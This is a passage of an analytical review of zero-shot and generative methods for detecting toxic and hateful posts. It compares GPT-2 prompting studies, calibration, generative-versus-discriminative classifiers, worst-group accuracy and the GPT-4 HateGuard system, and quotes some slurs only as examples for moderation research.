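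Wang and Chang didn't include a supervised classifier, but other researchers had trained classifiers on all three datasets. The comparisons are rough, because the test posts may differ:

- On SBIC, a GPT-2 model that Sap and colleagues fine-tuned on the labels had an F1 of 0.79 on offensive posts. Generative classification with samples had 0.62, which is about what a classifier would get by flagging everything if 45% of the posts were offensive.
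- On HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues' BERT models had a macro-F1 of 0.67 to 0.69 while separating three classes (hateful, offensive and normal), which is normally harder than separating two.
- On Civility, the best entry in a 2019 competition, also a fine-tuned BERT, had a macro-F1 of 0.83, as Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues report in *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019). A score of 0.57 would have placed somewhere between 90th and 96th out of 104 teams. Even a simple classifier that only looked at which words a tweet contained had 0.69.

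These classifiers learned from thousands of labels, over 13,000 for Civility, so their lead is little evidence of how the two approaches compare on harms with few labels. On common kinds of toxicity, though, GPT-2 large was far from a substitute for a trained classifier. Wang and Chang say that all the zero-shot methods beat random guessing only by a small margin.

### The wording of the prompt

Prompt wording made a bigger difference than the choice between the two prompting methods. On HateXplain, without samples, generative classification had a macro-F1 of 0.39 when the prompts asked for text with or without "offensive or toxic content", and 0.43 when they used "hatespeech" instead. It had 0.54 when the toxic prompt asked for text that "contains ethnic slur or insults black people". On Civility, macro-F1 was 0.42 with the general description and 0.48 with a longer one that mentioned ethnic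 slurs and insults to other people.

Yes/no prompting was just as sensitive to wording. On SBIC, asking whether the text showed "intentional offensiveness or toxicity" gave 0.55. Asking about "very hateful, aggressive, disrespectful language" gave 0.47, and a longer list of similar adjectives gave 0.35.

Wang and Chang conclude that GPT-2 doesn't understand that "hatespeech" means an attack on a group, so the prompt has to spell it out. The scores fit this explanation, but the better prompt both mentioned ethnic slurs and named Black people, who are among the most frequent targets in HateXplain. The improvement may come from a clearer definition of hate or from a hint about what the dataset contains, and only a clearer definition would carry over to other data. The result also casts doubt on the idea that a platform can change its policy by editing a prompt, because phrases that a person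 would read as near-synonyms produced quite different classifiers.

Wang and Chang used the best-performing prompt for each dataset, with both prompting methods. Finding that prompt takes labelled posts, even though the model never sees the labels. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) measured how much this kind of selection can affect accuracy when language models answer factual questions. Across nine models, the prompts that did best on a large set of labelled examples were on average 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate than prompts chosen using only five. Perez and colleagues argue that a method tuned this way should be compared with a supervised classifier given the same number of labels.

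Their task was different, so the 5 to 7 points don't transfer directly to toxicity. Still, generative classification with samples beats yes/no prompting by 0.04 to 0.07, and the word list by 0.05 on SBIC and 0.08 on HateXplain. The comparison with yes/no prompting is fairer, because Wang and Chang tuned both methods but not the word list, and they say they had a hard time getting yes/no prompts above chance. Someone facing a new kind of harm, with no labelled posts for choosing a prompt, should expect lower scores than those in the table.

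The word "doesn't" may be another weakness. The two prompts in a pair share most of their words, so the harmless prompt also mentions slurs and insults. If the negation has little effect on GPT-2's output, the two sums will be nearly equal, and irrelevant differences such as prompt length could determine the label.

There is some evidence that GPT-2 handles negation poorly. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) measured the log-probability that the smallest GPT-2 gives a word after an affirmative opening minus its log-probability after the negated one, almost the same quantity Wang and Chang used. They found that the model's response to negation depends mainly on a few attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) in its middle layers. Disabling those heads made the model less sensitive to negation on simple template sentences, but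 slightly more sensitive on an outside set of 360 sentence pairs. Since the heads had such different effects on the two kinds of sentence, they may not be reliable on a prompt followed by a tweet, though Al Mofael and colleagues didn't test such prompts.

Newer models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negation in 37 to 71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. An obvious alternative is a harmless prompt without a negation, such as one asking for a polite message, but Wang and Chang don't report trying one.

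### Why scoring the text might work better

Wang and Chang's main explanation is "improved contrastiveness". Scoring a post of 20 tokens gives the model 20 chances to distinguish toxic text from harmless text, while a yes/no answer gives it only one.

A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose each token of a toxic post gains 0.1 nats on average from the toxic prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across tokens. With one token, the gain is above zero only about 58% of the time. If the tokens vary independently, the average total gain grows in proportion to the length of the post, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length. The total is then above zero about 81% of the time with 20 tokens and 98% with 100.

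They also note that GPT-2 learned by predicting the next word of ordinary text, the same task that generative classification uses. Its training data may not have included any yes/no questions about toxicity. This explanation seems right for GPT-2, and it suggests that the advantage of generative classification should shrink in models trained to answer questions.

I find the argument from length less convincing as an account of these particular results.

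The yes/no method also processes every word of the post before it answers, so it has the same information. If length were the main reason, generative classification should also have won without samples, but it did so on only one of the three datasets. Wang and Chang don't report a comparison of short and long posts, which could have tested this explanation.

The yes/no method may also have had an unsuitable threshold. Wang and Chang's rule labels a post toxic if "Yes" is more probable than "No", even if the model tends to give one answer a higher probability regardless of the text. Min and colleagues tested a correction that needs no labels, dividing the probability of each answer by its probability when the input is empty. On one set of film reviews, with no examples in the prompt, this raised GPT-2 large's average accuracy from 63.0% to 80.3%, compared with 77.1% for scoring the text. At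 least on that task, most of the apparent advantage of scoring the text came from the bias in the uncorrected answers.

Larger GPT-2 models did better at generative classification, while yes/no prompting showed no clear trend with size. This gives some support to Wang and Chang's suggestion that a yes/no question fails to bring out what the model knows, so the results stay close to random and vary by chance.

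Yes/no prompting does improve with size when the models are much larger and the prompt includes labelled examples. In *Few-shot Instruction Prompts for Pretrained Language Models to Detect Social Biases*, Prabhumoye, Kocielnik and colleagues (2021) put 32 labelled posts in each prompt and tested models with 1.3, 8.3 and 530 billion parameters on SBIC. Their F1 scores on offensive posts were 0.73, 0.78 and 0.82, and only the largest model beat Sap and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2, which scored 0.79. Flagging every post would also score 0.73, because 57.8% of the test posts were offensive. The larger models were also better at ranking offensive posts above harmless ones, with scores rising from 0.62 to 0.79 on a measure where chance is 0.50.

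The largest model didn't score highest on every dataset. On another English dataset of hateful, offensive and profane posts, its macro-F1 was 0.66, compared with 0.79 for the best trained system. But the SBIC result makes it likely that GPT-2's small size was partly responsible for the weak yes/no scores in 2022.

### What the experiment tested about rare harms

Wang and Chang suggested that zero-shot detection might be more robust on the long tail, but they didn't measure it. They report no separate scores for small categories, new slurs or newly attacked groups, and none of the datasets covers a language other than English. If anything, HateXplain tests detection of common forms of hate. Mathew and colleagues found that the three most common words that annotators highlighted as reasons for a "hateful" label, two of them slurs, appear in 30% of the hateful posts. The best prompt was written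 around insults to Black people, one of the most frequent targets, so it is poorly suited to finding hate against a group that nobody has thought to mention.

Implicit toxicity is the only kind of long-tail harm that the data certainly contains, particularly in the SBIC jokes. Wang and Chang say that their approach can detect implicit toxicity that slur keywords miss, but their table of 12 example posts gives little support for this. Six of the posts are toxic, and GPT-2 caught two of them, both of which contain a word from the word list. It missed two others that contain listed words, a joke that alludes to slavery and a sexual joke about blonde women. It also missed the two toxic posts without a listed word, a pun about cruelty to a cat and a wish that a helicopter-style blade would behead some unnamed "animals".

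The results on harmless examples are more mixed. GPT-2 correctly passed a wrestling fan's excited swearing and a remark about office chairs that contains a mild vulgarity, so it wasn't just matching bad words. But it flagged a lonely New Year's message with a swear word in it, a news report about a murder suspect, a post about waiting for love and an automatic alert about a failed login. Wang and Chang picked these posts to illustrate successes and mistakes, so the posts can't be used to estimate how often each occurs.

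As a rough estimate, the F1 scores on SBIC imply that generative classification with samples correctly flagged about 33% of all posts as offensive, and the word list about 24%. At least a quarter or so of the model's correct detections must therefore have contained no listed word. However, if about 45% of the posts were offensive, the model also flagged roughly half of the harmless ones. A detector that flags so many posts will catch many implicitly offensive ones by chance. Finding out whether GPT-2 did better than chance would require scoring the posts without listed words separately.

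Wang and Chang also didn't test the claim that zero-shot detection is fairer to minority groups, because they didn't compare false alarms across groups.

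## Does generative classification help when labels or groups are rare?

Wang and Chang did not test rare harms, but other researchers have compared generative and discriminative classifiers on small training sets, on rare classes and on comments that mention minorities. In most of these comparisons the model learned from labelled examples, which a zero-shot detector doesn't do, so some of the advantages of generative classification may not apply to prompting.

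### Fewer examples, but a higher final error

The idea that generative classifiers suit small datasets goes back at least to *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001), which compares two simple methods, naive Bayes and logistic regression. For toxicity detection, naive Bayes is generative because it estimates how likely each word is in toxic posts and in harmless ones. It gets these probabilities by counting words, then multiplies them as if words occurred independently. Logistic regression, which is discriminative, gives every word a weight and adjusts all the weights together until the totals match the labels as well as possible.

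With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes. Both methods add up one number per word, but logistic regression finds the best set of numbers, while naive Bayes uses the ones its independence assumption implies. However, naive Bayes can reach its own best accuracy with fewer examples. With n features (here, words), logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to n, while naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to log n. If the vocabulary grows from 1,000 words to 100,000, logistic regression needs about 100 times as many examples, while naive Bayes may need only about two thirds more.

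The difference exists because naive Bayes estimates each word's probability separately, by counting. The chance that any one estimate is badly wrong falls exponentially as examples are added, so a few more examples are enough to estimate probabilities for many more words. Ng and Jordan therefore expected naive Bayes to do better with few examples and logistic regression to catch up as examples were added, and their 15 experiments on public datasets supported this.

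Their proof covers a version of logistic regression that minimises the number of training errors, but in practice people usually minimise the logistic loss, which is smoother. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) gives a similar bound for that loss. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, cite a 2008 study by Xue and Titterington that challenged the original result.

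The log n result also depends on conditions, and one that helps guarantee it is that a fixed share of the features carries information about the class. Toxic posts may not meet this condition, since a single slur among 20 ordinary words can make a post toxic. The theorem also describes how fast a classifier learns from labelled examples, so it doesn't predict how well a zero-shot detector will do. The detector has no labelled examples, and its information about toxic posts comes from pretraining and the prompt.

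The same crossover appears in some neural networks. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained a generative model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With 100 labelled examples per class, it beat BERT and two similar pretrained models on four of five datasets. On MultiNLI, for example, it scored 49.0 and the best pretrained model 42.7. With 500 examples per class, it scored 60.6 and the best pretrained model 68.8, and with all the data it trailed by almost 20 points. Ding and colleagues added a second stage of training that directly penalised wrong labels, so the model wasn't purely generative.

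### GPT-2 with 16 labelled examples

Min and colleagues tested the idea by prompting GPT-2 large with 16 labelled examples, without changing the model. None of their eleven datasets is about toxicity. They compared generative classification with direct prompting, in which the model gives a probability to each possible label, as in yes/no prompting. They did 20 runs per dataset, combining four wordings of the labels with five random draws of examples.

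The best generative variant averaged 58.9% accuracy, 3.1 points higher than the best direct variant at 55.8%. In the worst run for each dataset, the gap was 7.2 points (50.8% against 43.6%). The generative method was more consistent, but a direct variant had the single best run on most datasets. Consistency could matter for a new harm, because someone without a labelled test set can't tell a good prompt from a bad one.

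Without any examples, the generative method averaged 52.0% and plain direct prompting 43.5%. But most of this gap disappears with calibration, the correction mentioned earlier for a model's bias towards one answer:

calibrated score = p(label | text) / p(label | empty text)

Suppose that after a post the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.03 and "No" 0.01. Without the post, it gives "Yes" 0.06 and "No" 0.01. Calibration divides each probability with the post by the one without it, which gives 0.5 for "Yes" and 1.0 for "No", so the label is "No". "Yes" is more probable than "No" by default, and the post made it less so. Across the eleven datasets, calibration raised the average for direct classification to 50.5%.

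There is a close mathematical relation between calibrated direct prompting and generative classification, as Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov (2023) point out in *Gen-Z*. By Bayes' rule,

p(label | text) / p(label) = p(text | label) / p(text)

Calibration tries to measure the left side. On the right, p(text) is the same for every label, so only p(text | label), the generative score, affects the choice. If a language model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, both methods would always choose the same label. They differ in practice because the model estimates the two sides from different prompts, and those estimates need not agree.

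Calibrated direct prompting was ahead on five of the eleven datasets, all of them review datasets. It led by 3 to 12 points on all three that ask whether a review is positive or negative. The generative method's largest leads, of 13 to 14 points, came on two datasets with 10 and 14 topics. Without those two, calibrated direct prompting averages 53.7% and the generative method 52.4%. Toxicity detection is usually a choice between two labels and depends more on attitude than on topic, so it has more in common with the review tasks. This makes it doubtful that generative classification has much advantage over a calibrated yes/no question.

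Min and colleagues also found that generative models perform better with imbalanced labels and with labels absent from the training data. They used prompt tuning, a form of training. They placed a few artificial tokens before the input and used labelled examples to adjust only those tokens' internal values, leaving the rest of GPT-2 unchanged.

In one experiment, every example of one label was removed from the 16 training examples. On film reviews, the direct models then scored about 50%, because they had learned to give the only label they had seen. The tuned generative model scored 85.5%, better than either zero-shot method, plausibly because it had learned what film reviews look like in general, while the wording of each label still indicated what a positive or negative review would contain. A platform facing a new kind of harm similarly has plenty of harmless posts and no examples of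 the harm. Tuning a generative model on the harmless posts might therefore help, but the experiment didn't include toxic text.

Prompt tuning is an alternative to generative classification for handling rare classes. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Making Pretrained Language Models Good Long-tailed Learners*, found that it makes pretrained models at least good at classification when some classes have few examples. They attribute this mainly to the classifier's structure and parameterisation, and less to the structure of the input.

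### Training from scratch on 128 posts

Kasa and colleagues trained all their models from scratch on nine datasets. They varied the number of labelled examples from 128 to the full dataset and used models with 1, 6 and 12 layers. The discriminative model was an encoder, the type of network behind BERT. One of the generative models, similar to GPT-2, learned to predict each text given its label. It then classified new texts by comparing their probability under each label, as Wang and Chang did.

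With 12 layers and little data, this generative model beat the encoder. Its advantage shrank with more data, as the theory predicts. With one layer, all the models were close to random on small datasets, and only the encoder kept improving with more data.

Model capacity probably explains the difference. A generative model has to learn how people write as well as how writing relates to the label, which gives it more to learn from. Tweets in the hate speech dataset average 30 tokens, so 128 of them provide about 3,800 tokens to predict, compared with 128 labels for an encoder. A large model can use the extra information, but a one-layer model has little capacity, and if it uses most of that to predict ordinary words, it has less left for the features that distinguish the classes.

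The hate speech dataset consists of about 25,000 tweets in three classes. In the training set, 5.8% of tweets are hateful, 77.5% are offensive but not hateful, and 16.7% are neither. A random sample of 128 training tweets would contain about seven hateful ones. Kasa and colleagues used weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size, so the hateful class has little effect on the score. On their test tweets, a classifier that labelled everything "offensive" would have a weighted F1 of 0.66. One that labelled the other two classes perfectly but called every hateful tweet "offensive" would reach 0.92, while its macro-F1, which counts all classes equally, would be 0.66.

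They present the hate speech results as curves of weighted F1 without exact figures, so the experiment doesn't show whether any model found the hateful tweets. They do say that some patterns held on all nine datasets. For example, the best model with six layers and little data was a diffusion model, which learns to restore text after some of the words have been hidden. This training is generative, but the model classifies a post by filling in a hidden label rather than by scoring the text, so its success isn't direct evidence for the 2022 method.

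The GPT-like model was also more sensitive to damaged text. Averaged over the nine datasets, the 12-layer version trained on all the data lost 10% of its score when 38% of the tokens were randomly deleted, while the encoder lost that much only when 51% were deleted. With random replacement, the same loss occurred at 29% and 32%. People who want to evade moderation often misspell words. Random replacement only crudely imitates this, but strange spellings may more easily confuse a method that has to account for every token.

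### Shortcuts and worst-group accuracy

Supervised classifiers can learn to associate mentions of minorities with toxicity. This is an example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without being the reason for it.

A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still do badly on a small group of comments. Suppose it gets 98% of 9,800 comments right, but only half of another 200, which are harmless and mention Muslims. Its overall accuracy is 97%. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 50%.

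*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) measured this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity and for the groups they mention. All the models were trained from scratch, without using group information. The generative classifier replaces the usual marker at the start of a text with a special token for its class, toxic or harmless, and learns to predict the words that follow. To classify a comment, it computes the comment's probability with each token and picks the class that makes the comment more probable.

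| Training method | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard discriminative training | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| Learning from Failure | 87.9 | 49.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 89.2 | 55.6 |
| Discriminative training with balanced classes | 90.1 | 58.1 |
| Discriminative training, same network as the generative model | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Generative training | 79.8 | 61.4 |

Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice try to counter shortcuts by focusing a second model's training on examples that a first model gets wrong. On the worst group, the generative classifier did better than either method. It also scored 61.4% on that group, against 35.7% for a discriminative model with exactly the same network, so the network's size and design can't explain the gain. But it misclassified about 20% of all comments, more than twice as many as with standard training.

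Under the proposed mechanism, if a discriminative model can label most training comments correctly from the mention of a group alone, it soon has almost no error left on them. Training corrects a model in proportion to its errors, so the model learns almost nothing more from these comments and memorises the remaining exceptions. A generative model has to predict every word of every comment. Knowing that a comment mentions Black people helps it predict only a few of those words, so it keeps learning from the rest.

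Li, Kumar and Pathak checked this by tracking how strongly each comment pushed the model to change during training. In the discriminative model, the push from typical comments quickly vanished. In the generative model, it stayed at about the same level for typical comments and for a rare group, toxic comments about Black people. They also tested whether predicting the words helps by itself, by training a discriminative model to predict both the words and the label. Its worst-group accuracy was 35.4%, no better than before, so the benefit depends on predicting the text *given the label*.

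It's less clear what the higher worst-group accuracy means for minorities, because the published figure doesn't identify the worst group. If that group is harmless comments that mention a minority, the generative model wrongly flags fewer of them. If it is toxic comments that mention a minority, the model catches more abuse. The second is quite possible, because the model's rule for text, as the paper describes it, compares the two probabilities without accounting for most comments being harmless. A model that ignores this base rate flags too many comments, which raises accuracy on toxic groups and lowers it overall.

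A discriminative model with a lower threshold might then achieve some of the same gain. Li, Kumar and Pathak show that, across many training runs, generative models had better worst-group accuracy than discriminative models with similar overall accuracy. But they compared models trained with different settings, so their result doesn't show how one good model would perform at different thresholds.

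They also used artificial data to test when the generative approach does better. Each example had one feature that determined the class, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time, and over a thousand features of noise. A simple generative classifier put almost no weight on the shortcut after only 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the researchers made the first feature less reliable, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression, both overall and on the rare group. This suggests that the generative approach may struggle with implicit toxicity, where no word or phrase reliably signals the harm. The insults and slurs that mark explicit abuse are closer to the reliable feature in the first experiment.

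### Zero-shot scoring of hate speech

Kumar and colleagues came closer to Wang and Chang's method by scoring hate speech with no labelled examples. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest GPT-2. Their prompts describe the text instead of giving an instruction, as in "This Stormfront post uses hateful language". The harmless version replaces "hateful" with "innocuous". This avoids the word "doesn't", which may have weakened the 2022 prompts. They also had ChatGPT paraphrase each description and summed the probabilities over up to ten versions.

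The table gives macro-F1 scores. The first test uses data from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The other four use ETHOS, a collection of social media comments labeled by the target of the hate.

| Test | Direct | Calibrated direct | Calibrated direct, several wordings | Generative | Generative, several wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront | 0.147 | 0.387 | 0.299 | 0.558 | 0.626 |
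| National origin | 0.508 | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.504 | 0.563 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.338 | 0.525 | 0.553 | 0.527 | 0.623 |
| Race | 0.274 | 0.545 | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.605 |
| Religion | 0.482 | 0.623 | 0.628 | 0.629 | 0.701 |

On Stormfront, the generative method is well ahead. The uncalibrated direct method probably labelled nearly every post hateful, since always choosing the larger class would have scored at least 0.33. On the four ETHOS tests, calibrated direct prompting and generative classification are about equal with a single wording, except on national origin, where the direct method leads. Combining several wordings puts the generative method ahead on the other three tests, but helps the direct method much less. On national origin, uncalibrated direct prompting with several wordings, which isn't in the table, scored highest at 0.632.

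The reliability that Min and colleagues found with a few examples seems to extend to zero-shot detection, especially if one averages over paraphrases. Adding labelled examples to the prompt didn't help much. On Stormfront, the best of several methods that used 8 or 16 examples reached 0.573.

The ETHOS tests provide less evidence about detecting hate against rare targets than they seem to. For religion, the two descriptions were "contains hate-speech about religion" and "contains hate-speech about something". Both describe a hateful comment, so the model only has to recognise the target.

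This wording also shows why protection against shortcuts may not carry over to zero-shot models. In Li, Kumar and Pathak's experiment, the protection comes from training on labels, which a zero-shot model hasn't had. Scoring the text may even bring out associations between minorities and abuse that the model learned from web text. Suppose a description that mentions hate and religion makes the word "Muslim" 1.5 nats more probable than a neutral description does, and the other words of a harmless post are equally probable under both. The post's log-odds are then 1.5, so it gets an 82% probability of being hateful because of one word. Naming the group in both descriptions can reduce this, but only for groups the prompt writer has thought of. Kumar and colleagues don't report false alarms on harmless posts that mention each group, which would show how serious the problem is.

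### Computing cost and access to probabilities

Generative classification runs the model over the post once for every wording of every label. Two labels with ten wordings each take 20 passes, and ten categories of harm plus a harmless label would take 110. Kasa and colleagues point out that the passes can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation. Li, Kumar and Pathak say generative classifiers currently require too much computation to be practical, particularly the image models they also tested.

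Yes/no prompting takes less compute than generative classification. If the post comes first in the prompt, the model can process it once and reuse the result for several short questions. In generative classification, the description comes first and affects how the model processes every word after it, so the model has to process the post again for each description. Calibration adds very little compute, because the model computes the probabilities for an empty text once and uses them for every post.

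The method also requires the probability of each token in the input. Anyone running an open-weight model can compute these, but commercial chat services generally return only the model's reply, sometimes with the probabilities of the tokens in it. The method therefore can't be used with many of the strongest models.

Even with full access, chat models may be unsuitable. Kumar and colleagues used only models without instruction tuning because, they argued, it mainly trains models to predict answers from inputs. Safety training could also cause problems, because training a model to refuse requests for abuse makes a refusal more likely after "Write a text that contains ethnic slurs". This could make a real slur less probable after the toxic prompt than after the harmless one.

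There appears to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that scores the likelihood of toxic text with a current model, so the size of these problems is unknown. Recent work tends to ask the model questions instead. For example, *xList-Hate* (2026) breaks hate speech into a checklist of yes/no questions that a language model answers one at a time. A small decision tree then combines the answers into a label.

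## New slurs and new targets: HateGuard and three waves of online hate

When a public event sets off a new kind of abuse, retraining a supervised classifier can take months, and the abuse may have peaked by then. In *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues (2023) tracked hateful hashtags on Twitter and found that the anti-Asian ones peaked between February and March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They built HateGuard, a prompting method for GPT-4 that they update for new waves by adding words to the prompt. Their study, unlike the GPT-2 experiments, was designed to test detection of new slurs and of hate against newly attacked groups.

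### How words become slurs

Some slurs are new words, such as "maskhole", a pandemic insult for people who refused to wear masks. A reader who has never seen it can guess the meaning from its parts. Other slurs are old words with an added meaning. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) gives "snowflake" and "ratchet" as examples, which still refer to weather and tools but are also insults. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) describes a similar use of the name "Abdul" on extremist platforms. A word list can't tell these insults from the ordinary uses, so it would also flag weather reports and mentions of people called Abdul.

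Supervised classifiers also depend on when their training data was written. Franzese and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which hate speech models lost more than 10 to 15% of their macro-F1 on posts written long before or after that data. A prompted model is similarly limited by its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. This matters most for words like "snowflake", which give no hint that they are insults.

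### 4,000 tweets from three waves

Vishwamitra and colleagues used hashtags to collect tweets from December 2019 to December 2022 about the pandemic, the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Crowdworkers labelled 4,000 of the tweets, and two of the researchers checked and corrected the labels. The labelled set has 2,696 tweets about the pandemic, 704 about the Capitol attack and 600 about the invasion. Of these, 1,647 (41%) are labelled hateful.

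The definition of hate covers hostility towards members of any "designated sector of society", so it includes attacks on people who refuse masks or vaccines, as well as attacks on named individuals. Under a definition that requires a protected group, such as Röttger and colleagues', abuse of anti-maskers would not be hate speech.

Four existing moderation tools did badly on these tweets, finding between 15% and 31% of the hateful ones. Perspective API had an F1 of 0.38, Microsoft's Azure tool 0.31, Clarifai's 0.27 and IBM's 0.25. Flagging every tweet would have given 0.58. But the tools' developers had not trained them on this definition of hate, so the low scores don't show how much of the problem was new vocabulary.

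### From a few tweets to a prompt

HateGuard starts with a small set of tweets that human moderators picked as examples of a new wave. In the experiment, the researchers drew 10 to 20 from the first month of each quarter. The program KeyBERT extracts keywords from these tweets, and HateGuard then looks them up in WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English, to check whether they are new. Ten early tweets about masks yielded one target, "antimaskers", and two derogatory terms, "maskhole" and "maskoff". HateGuard then extracts more terms from the tweets it flags. By the end of the build-up to the mask wave, its list had grown to 39 targets and terms.

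The dictionary check suits invented words, but it may well miss a word like "snowflake", which is already in the dictionary. A wrongly flagged tweet can also add a harmless word to the list, which creates some risk of a feedback loop.

The program inserts the new targets and terms into a fixed set of questions. GPT-4 answers them in order, and each answer feeds into later ones:

1. **Target.** Does the text mention an identity, such as a nationality, an age group or being an anti-masker, or a named individual?
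2. **Derogation.** Does it contain insulting or disparaging words, allowing for casual swearing?
3. **Direction.** Are those words aimed at the target?
4. **Incitement.** Do they incite hate against the target?
5. **Conclusion.** Given these answers, is the text hate speech?

This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. In HateGuard, unlike in *xList-Hate*, the language model also draws the conclusion.

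The third question deals with tweets that name a nationality but insult something else, such as one that mentions the Chinese New Year and then complains about a "stupid camera".

Vishwamitra and colleagues illustrate the advantage of the chain with the tweet "Another maskhole who thought he was beyond getting the virus". It names no group or individual and contains no established slur. With the updated prompt, GPT-4 can recognise anti-maskers as a target and "maskhole" as a derogatory term for them. The word is clearly aimed at the man because he refused to wear a mask, so the third answer is also yes. The fourth answer is more doubtful, because the tweet mocks someone for catching a virus and many readers would say it doesn't incite anything.

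GPT-4 did sometimes stop at that step. One tweet joked that teenagers should hand out sanitiser at a synagogue because nobody wanted them around anyway. GPT-4 identified an age group as the target and found a derogatory phrase directed at it. But it judged the tweet belittling rather than inciting and concluded that it wasn't hate, which matched the human label.

### Results by quarter

The main comparison was with two supervised classifiers. One was a BERT model trained on HateXplain, and the other was Tweet-NLP, a model for Twitter posts. Vishwamitra and colleagues tested both without retraining in the first quarter, then retrained them for each later quarter on the labelled tweets from earlier quarters. Each quarter combines tweets from the same months of 2020 for the pandemic, 2021 for the Capitol attack and 2022 for the invasion.

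| Quarter | Tweets | HateGuard accuracy (%) | HateGuard recall | BERT accuracy (%) | BERT recall | Tweet-NLP accuracy (%) | Tweet-NLP recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 928 | 95 | 0.94 | 74 | 0.34 | 70 | 0.23 |
| April–June | 893 | 94 | 0.93 | 82 | 0.71 | 83 | 0.77 |
| July–September | 1,148 | 94 | 0.93 | 84 | 0.79 | 84 | 0.80 |
| October–December | 1,031 | 94 | 0.92 | 83 | 0.80 | 83 | 0.80 |

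HateGuard was accurate from the start, while the trained classifiers initially missed most of the hate. Retraining BERT once on fewer than a thousand tweets then doubled its recall. Some of that gain probably came from learning the new definition of hate rather than new words, because HateXplain's labels don't treat anti-maskers as a target group.

### How much of this is GPT-4, and how much is the prompt?

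Vishwamitra and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a general hate speech prompt from an earlier study, with no new terms and no chain of questions.

| Wave | Plain prompt: accuracy (%) | Precision | Recall | HateGuard: accuracy (%) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ageism | 84 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Anti-Asian | 87 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Masks | 84 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
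| Vaccines | 85 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| US Capitol | 83 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Ukraine | 87 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Averaged over all the tweets, the plain prompt was about 85% accurate, which is 11 points better than BERT in the first quarter but only 1 to 3 points better after BERT was retrained. So GPT-4 with the plain prompt had a clear advantage for about one quarter, until there were labels to train BERT on, and the rest of HateGuard's lead came from its own prompt.

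HateGuard's prompt did little to help GPT-4 find more hate. The plain prompt already caught 88% or more of the hateful tweets in every wave except the one about masks, and on anti-Asian hate it caught slightly more than HateGuard. HateGuard mainly improved precision. In the Ukraine wave, the scores imply that both prompts found a little over 220 of the 237 hateful tweets, but the plain prompt wrongly flagged about 58 harmless ones and HateGuard about 12. Unfamiliar slurs were probably not GPT-4's main difficulty, since the plain prompt would then have missed many more hateful tweets. The mask wave may be an exception, because recall there rose from 0.80 to 0.93. But the new prompt both defined "maskhole" and listed anti-maskers as a target, so the definition alone may not explain the gain.

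Vishwamitra and colleagues credit much of the improvement to step-by-step reasoning, but they didn't test the reasoning and the new terms separately, so their results can't confirm this. Other evidence suggests that reasoning alone isn't enough. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Covert Toxicity Detection by Retrieving and Generating References*, found that a generic chain-of-thought prompt lowered zero-shot F1 on implicit hate from 0.593 to 0.572, and on hate expressed with emoji from 0.873 to 0.845. Having a model first spell out what the post implied raised the scores to 0.615 and 0.875. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model still did much better on implicit hate, at 0.733. HateGuard's questions probably help because they check whether a tweet meets each part of a particular definition.

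### A prompt that resembles the annotators' instructions

The annotators answered nearly the same questions as GPT-4. Following a codebook, they recorded which identities the text mentions, with "anti-masker" and "anti-vaxxer" among the options, and whether it names an individual. They then checked for derogatory words, whether those words target the identity or individual, and whether the text is a real attack or mere criticism. HateGuard therefore had the rules behind the labels, while the plain prompt had a general question and BERT had only labelled examples.

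This makes the comparison a poor test of whether GPT-4 understands new slurs. It matters less for a test of moderation, since a platform can put its own rules in the prompt, as it would with a model that reads written policies. The two researchers who checked the labels had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.84. With 41% of tweets hateful, that corresponds to agreeing on about 92% of all tweets. HateGuard matched the final labels on 94 to 95%, so it had little room to do better.

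HateGuard is also not purely zero-shot. GPT-4 received no labelled tweets, but people had to notice each wave and choose examples for the program to extract terms from. That is far less work than labelling 900 tweets, though it depends on someone recognising the new abuse early.

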